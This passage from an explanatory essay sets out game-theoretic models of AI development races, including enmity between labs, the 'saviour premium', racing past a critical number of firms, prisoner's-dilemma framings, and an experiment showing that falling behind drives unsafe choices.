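The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in all three rows, so motives make a large difference here. But the calculation uses the laggard's enmity, and the leader's has no effect, which is easy to miss because the paper gives every team the same enmity. A leader who would be happy to see a rival succeed must still cut its safety to 0.5 if the laggard's enmity is 0.4. It has no reason to let the laggard win instead, because the laggard would have to be even less safe to finish first.

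That changes if the leader can commit in advance. Suppose it publicly binds itself to complete safety and lets the laggard win. The laggard then only needs to cut its safety to just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The leader will prefer this if its enmity is below about 0.38. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival follows a similar logic. Idealism can make a leader safer if it makes the leader willing to lose. But this only works if the laggard believes that the leader won't rejoin the race, and if no third team is close enough to take the leader's place.

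### When sincere concern works like greed

An idealist can easily have more enmity than a profiteer. A profiteer would lose the market to a successful rival but could still benefit from the rival's medical discoveries, so their enmity might be 0.3. An idealist who expects the rival to set up a dictatorship, as Musk feared DeepMind would, might have an enmity of 0.9. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.67 if the profiteer is behind it, but only 0.22 if the idealist is.

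Fear that a rival will cause extinction differs slightly from enmity, which measures how a team feels about a rival that succeeds safely, but the two have the same effect. Suppose the laggard has no enmity but thinks the leader's precautions are only half as effective as they look. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.5*s* to the laggard, the same as with an enmity of 0.5. The leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4, even if its precautions are as good as it claims.

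Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". If *D* is the harm from a catastrophe and π is the chance that a developer's AI is safe, the premium is

*D*(π_self − π_rival)

Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the cost of launching, and a developer thinks its own AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. The premium is then ten times the cost of launching, so the developer would launch first even if it expected no profit. The premium also grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals will both have this reason to hurry if each believes its own AI is safer.

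Concern does not have this effect when developers trust one another's values and competence. In the two-team model, the leader can be completely safe whenever the laggard's enmity is no larger than the lead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses very low enmity, since OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. This helps only if OpenAI thinks an actual rival would build such AGI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

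The risk depends as much on the size of the lead as on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, while a very hostile laggard that is already close to the leader will cut corners for a chance at an advantage. Since the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, even moderate distrust between them could be dangerous.

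### More teams, and knowing who is ahead

To get an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
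|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | None | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Better motives help less when more teams are racing. When every team's capabilities are public, halving everyone's enmity lowers the risk by 25 percentage points with two teams but by only 16 with five. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

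Extra teams nearly always raise the risk. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The paper's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. But this result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) models races in which luck also affects who wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is then usually safer than private knowledge, because rivals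 who discover that they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only if small leads nearly always decide the race. AI companies can see from public rankings roughly where they stand, and whether this makes their race safer depends largely on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse for a team than getting nothing of value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that may be better off if nobody builds AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

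If the number of firms is below a critical level, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it. Above that level, firms can expect to lose from AGI, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that quits would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

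An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm and that doom would cost every firm 40. The risk of doom is 19% with three firms and 21% with four. With three, reaching AGI is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 40, or +0.5. With four, it is worth −0.5, so the critical number lies between three and four. The table shows what one of the four can expect:

| Choice | A firm that values only its own success | A firm that values any firm's safe success equally |
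|---|---|---|
| Stay in the race | −6.4 | −0.5 |
| Quit alone | −7.6 | +0.5 |
| All four quit | 0 | 0 |

The selfish firm stays, even though it would be much better off if everyone quit. The firm with no enmity quits, because its departure makes the race slightly safer and it doesn't mind who wins. Motives therefore still matter above the critical number, but a firm needs an unusually pure motive to leave. Even a firm with that motive may stay if it believes it is safer than the other three.

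Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. Restricting computing power when there are only a few firms would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety. This would concentrate power in a few companies, which many of the founders feared.

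The model may also explain why some executives warn about AGI while spending billions of dollars on it. They may sincerely prefer a slower race but see no gain in slowing down alone, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said of their companies. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may then support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Support for such rules is therefore weak evidence of idealism. The model does leave a single firm one way to help, which is to commit convincingly to going slower, since its competitors should then slow down too.

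Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion. Let *V* be the value of the prize and *I* the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, launching first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. Standing by while an equally careful rival launches is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels out when the developer compares them, and the developer launches if

π*V* > *I*

Suppose that *I* is 1, π is 80% and *D* is 100. The developer will launch for any prize above 1.25, although the prize would have to exceed 26.25 to make the launch worthwhile in itself. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the second threshold would rise to 51.25, but the first would stay at 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

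The catastrophe term, *D*, cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one developer waits, the other will launch immediately with the same risk. If waiting gave both more time for safety research, *D* would matter again. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and making them share the prize. If the loser received 40% of the prize, developers would hurry to be first only if it were worth more than 6.25, instead of 1.25. If the prize were split equally, nobody would hurry. Sharing the prize gives a greedy developer the same reason not to hurry that an idealist has when it trusts its rival.

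### When holding back is rational

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, study the choice before the race has started. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Accelerating against a rival that holds back is worthwhile if

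(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%. The left side is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 5, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would have had at the normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers each payoff by 20, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But if one accelerates, the other will too, because the danger is then there whatever it does and cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since a large danger can keep a race from starting but may not stop one that is under way.

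The gap between *A* and *B* represents enmity. If the countries trusted each other more and *B* rose to 80, the left side would fall to 4. A loss of only 5 from the danger would then be enough to make mutual restraint stable. More trust can therefore help stabilize restraint, just as more fear of AI can.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it every round until one of them gets AGI. Restraint is easier while AGI is far away, because the ordinary profits from each round matter more. In the example with a danger of 5, the temptation to accelerate is 12 − 5 = 7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as the normal pace earns at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn at least 7 more. For companies, the normal pace may well earn less than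 accelerating, because customers want the newest model.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that people who consider doom a serious possibility are already in a more hopeful game than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoff is 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, *W* for winning, and −*D* for doom. If the probability of doom is higher than *W*/(*W* + *D*), building it alone is a bad bet, so each side wants to pause as long as it expects the other to pause. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

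This threshold is the same however bad it would be to lose the race, since nobody loses if both sides pause. But the worse losing would be, the more each side must trust the other before it pauses. Suppose that winning is worth 10, doom is worth −90 and the chance of doom is 20%. A developer who thinks a rival's victory would be no worse than the present should pause if it is at least 29% sure that the rival will pause too. A developer who thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as doom needs to be 80% sure. Fear that a rival would become a tyrant therefore doesn't make an agreement to pause irrational, but it makes reliable checks on compliance much more important.

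One reader of the post objected that building superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Such a leader might consider winning as good as doom is bad, which raises the threshold to 50%. With a 20% chance of doom, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma again. The wish to end death can therefore make mutual restraint unstable even when a leader has no particular dislike of the rival.

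### Whether the race is real

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and then question its payoffs. At first, two countries that hold back get 3 each, a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, and two that race get 2 each. They lower the payoff for two racing countries to 1 each because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because AGI might not let the winner dominate everyone else. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre.

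These changes remove the gain from racing against a country that holds back. But racing still does at least as well as holding back whatever the rival does, so the case for restraint also depends on the paper's claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. The second claim can be enough. Suppose a rival would hold back 60% of the time if its opponent did, but only 30% if its opponent raced. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

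In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think countries were racing to AGI yet. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still find that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Wire China takes the same view of China and AGI. Chinese companies such as Alibaba have declared the goal, but this does not show that their government has adopted it.

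Many people in Washington, however, believe that a race has begun. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting this view in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. If enough American officials accept it and act on it, China may conclude that it has to race too, and the belief in a race would then have helped to cause one.

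The race between companies is much harder to dismiss, since they have often changed their plans soon after a rival succeeded. Some also cite China as a reason not to slow down. If China is not racing, that reason is mistaken, but each company would still have to worry about the others.

### One winner, less safety for more speed, and fixed motives

Most of these models assume that whoever is first determines the outcome. If a close second does nearly as well, there is less reason to cut corners. But if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, the race is more dangerous. In the first example, with an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.3. The laggard's lower safety does no harm in the model because the laggard never launches its AI. If it did, and the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 50% to 15%. *Uncertainty, Information,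 and Risk in International Technology Races* likewise finds that a race is more dangerous the more its eventual loser affects safety.

The models also assume that developers gain speed by giving up safety. This is often true of testing, since a company that skips a month of tests can release a month earlier. It is less true of reliability, because customers may refuse to use an agent that ignores their instructions, and an accident could turn the public against the developer. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that making a technology safer can encourage states to use riskier versions of it, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

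The models' most doubtful assumption is that motives are fixed. They treat each team's enmity as a number set before the race begins, but the founders of OpenAI grew to distrust one another while working together. A race can create enmity, which then makes the race worse. Cooperation might also reduce enmity, and the models leave out that effect too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests how strongly people respond to a rival. The researchers paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

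The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but there was no significant difference. The participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. But in the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafely in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker.

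The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so the patterns need testing in another experiment. The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment also measured attitudes to risk, not ideals, so it can't show that an idealist would have played like everyone else. Still, players who began with an unsafe choice were more likely to make unsafe choices later, whatever their opponents did.
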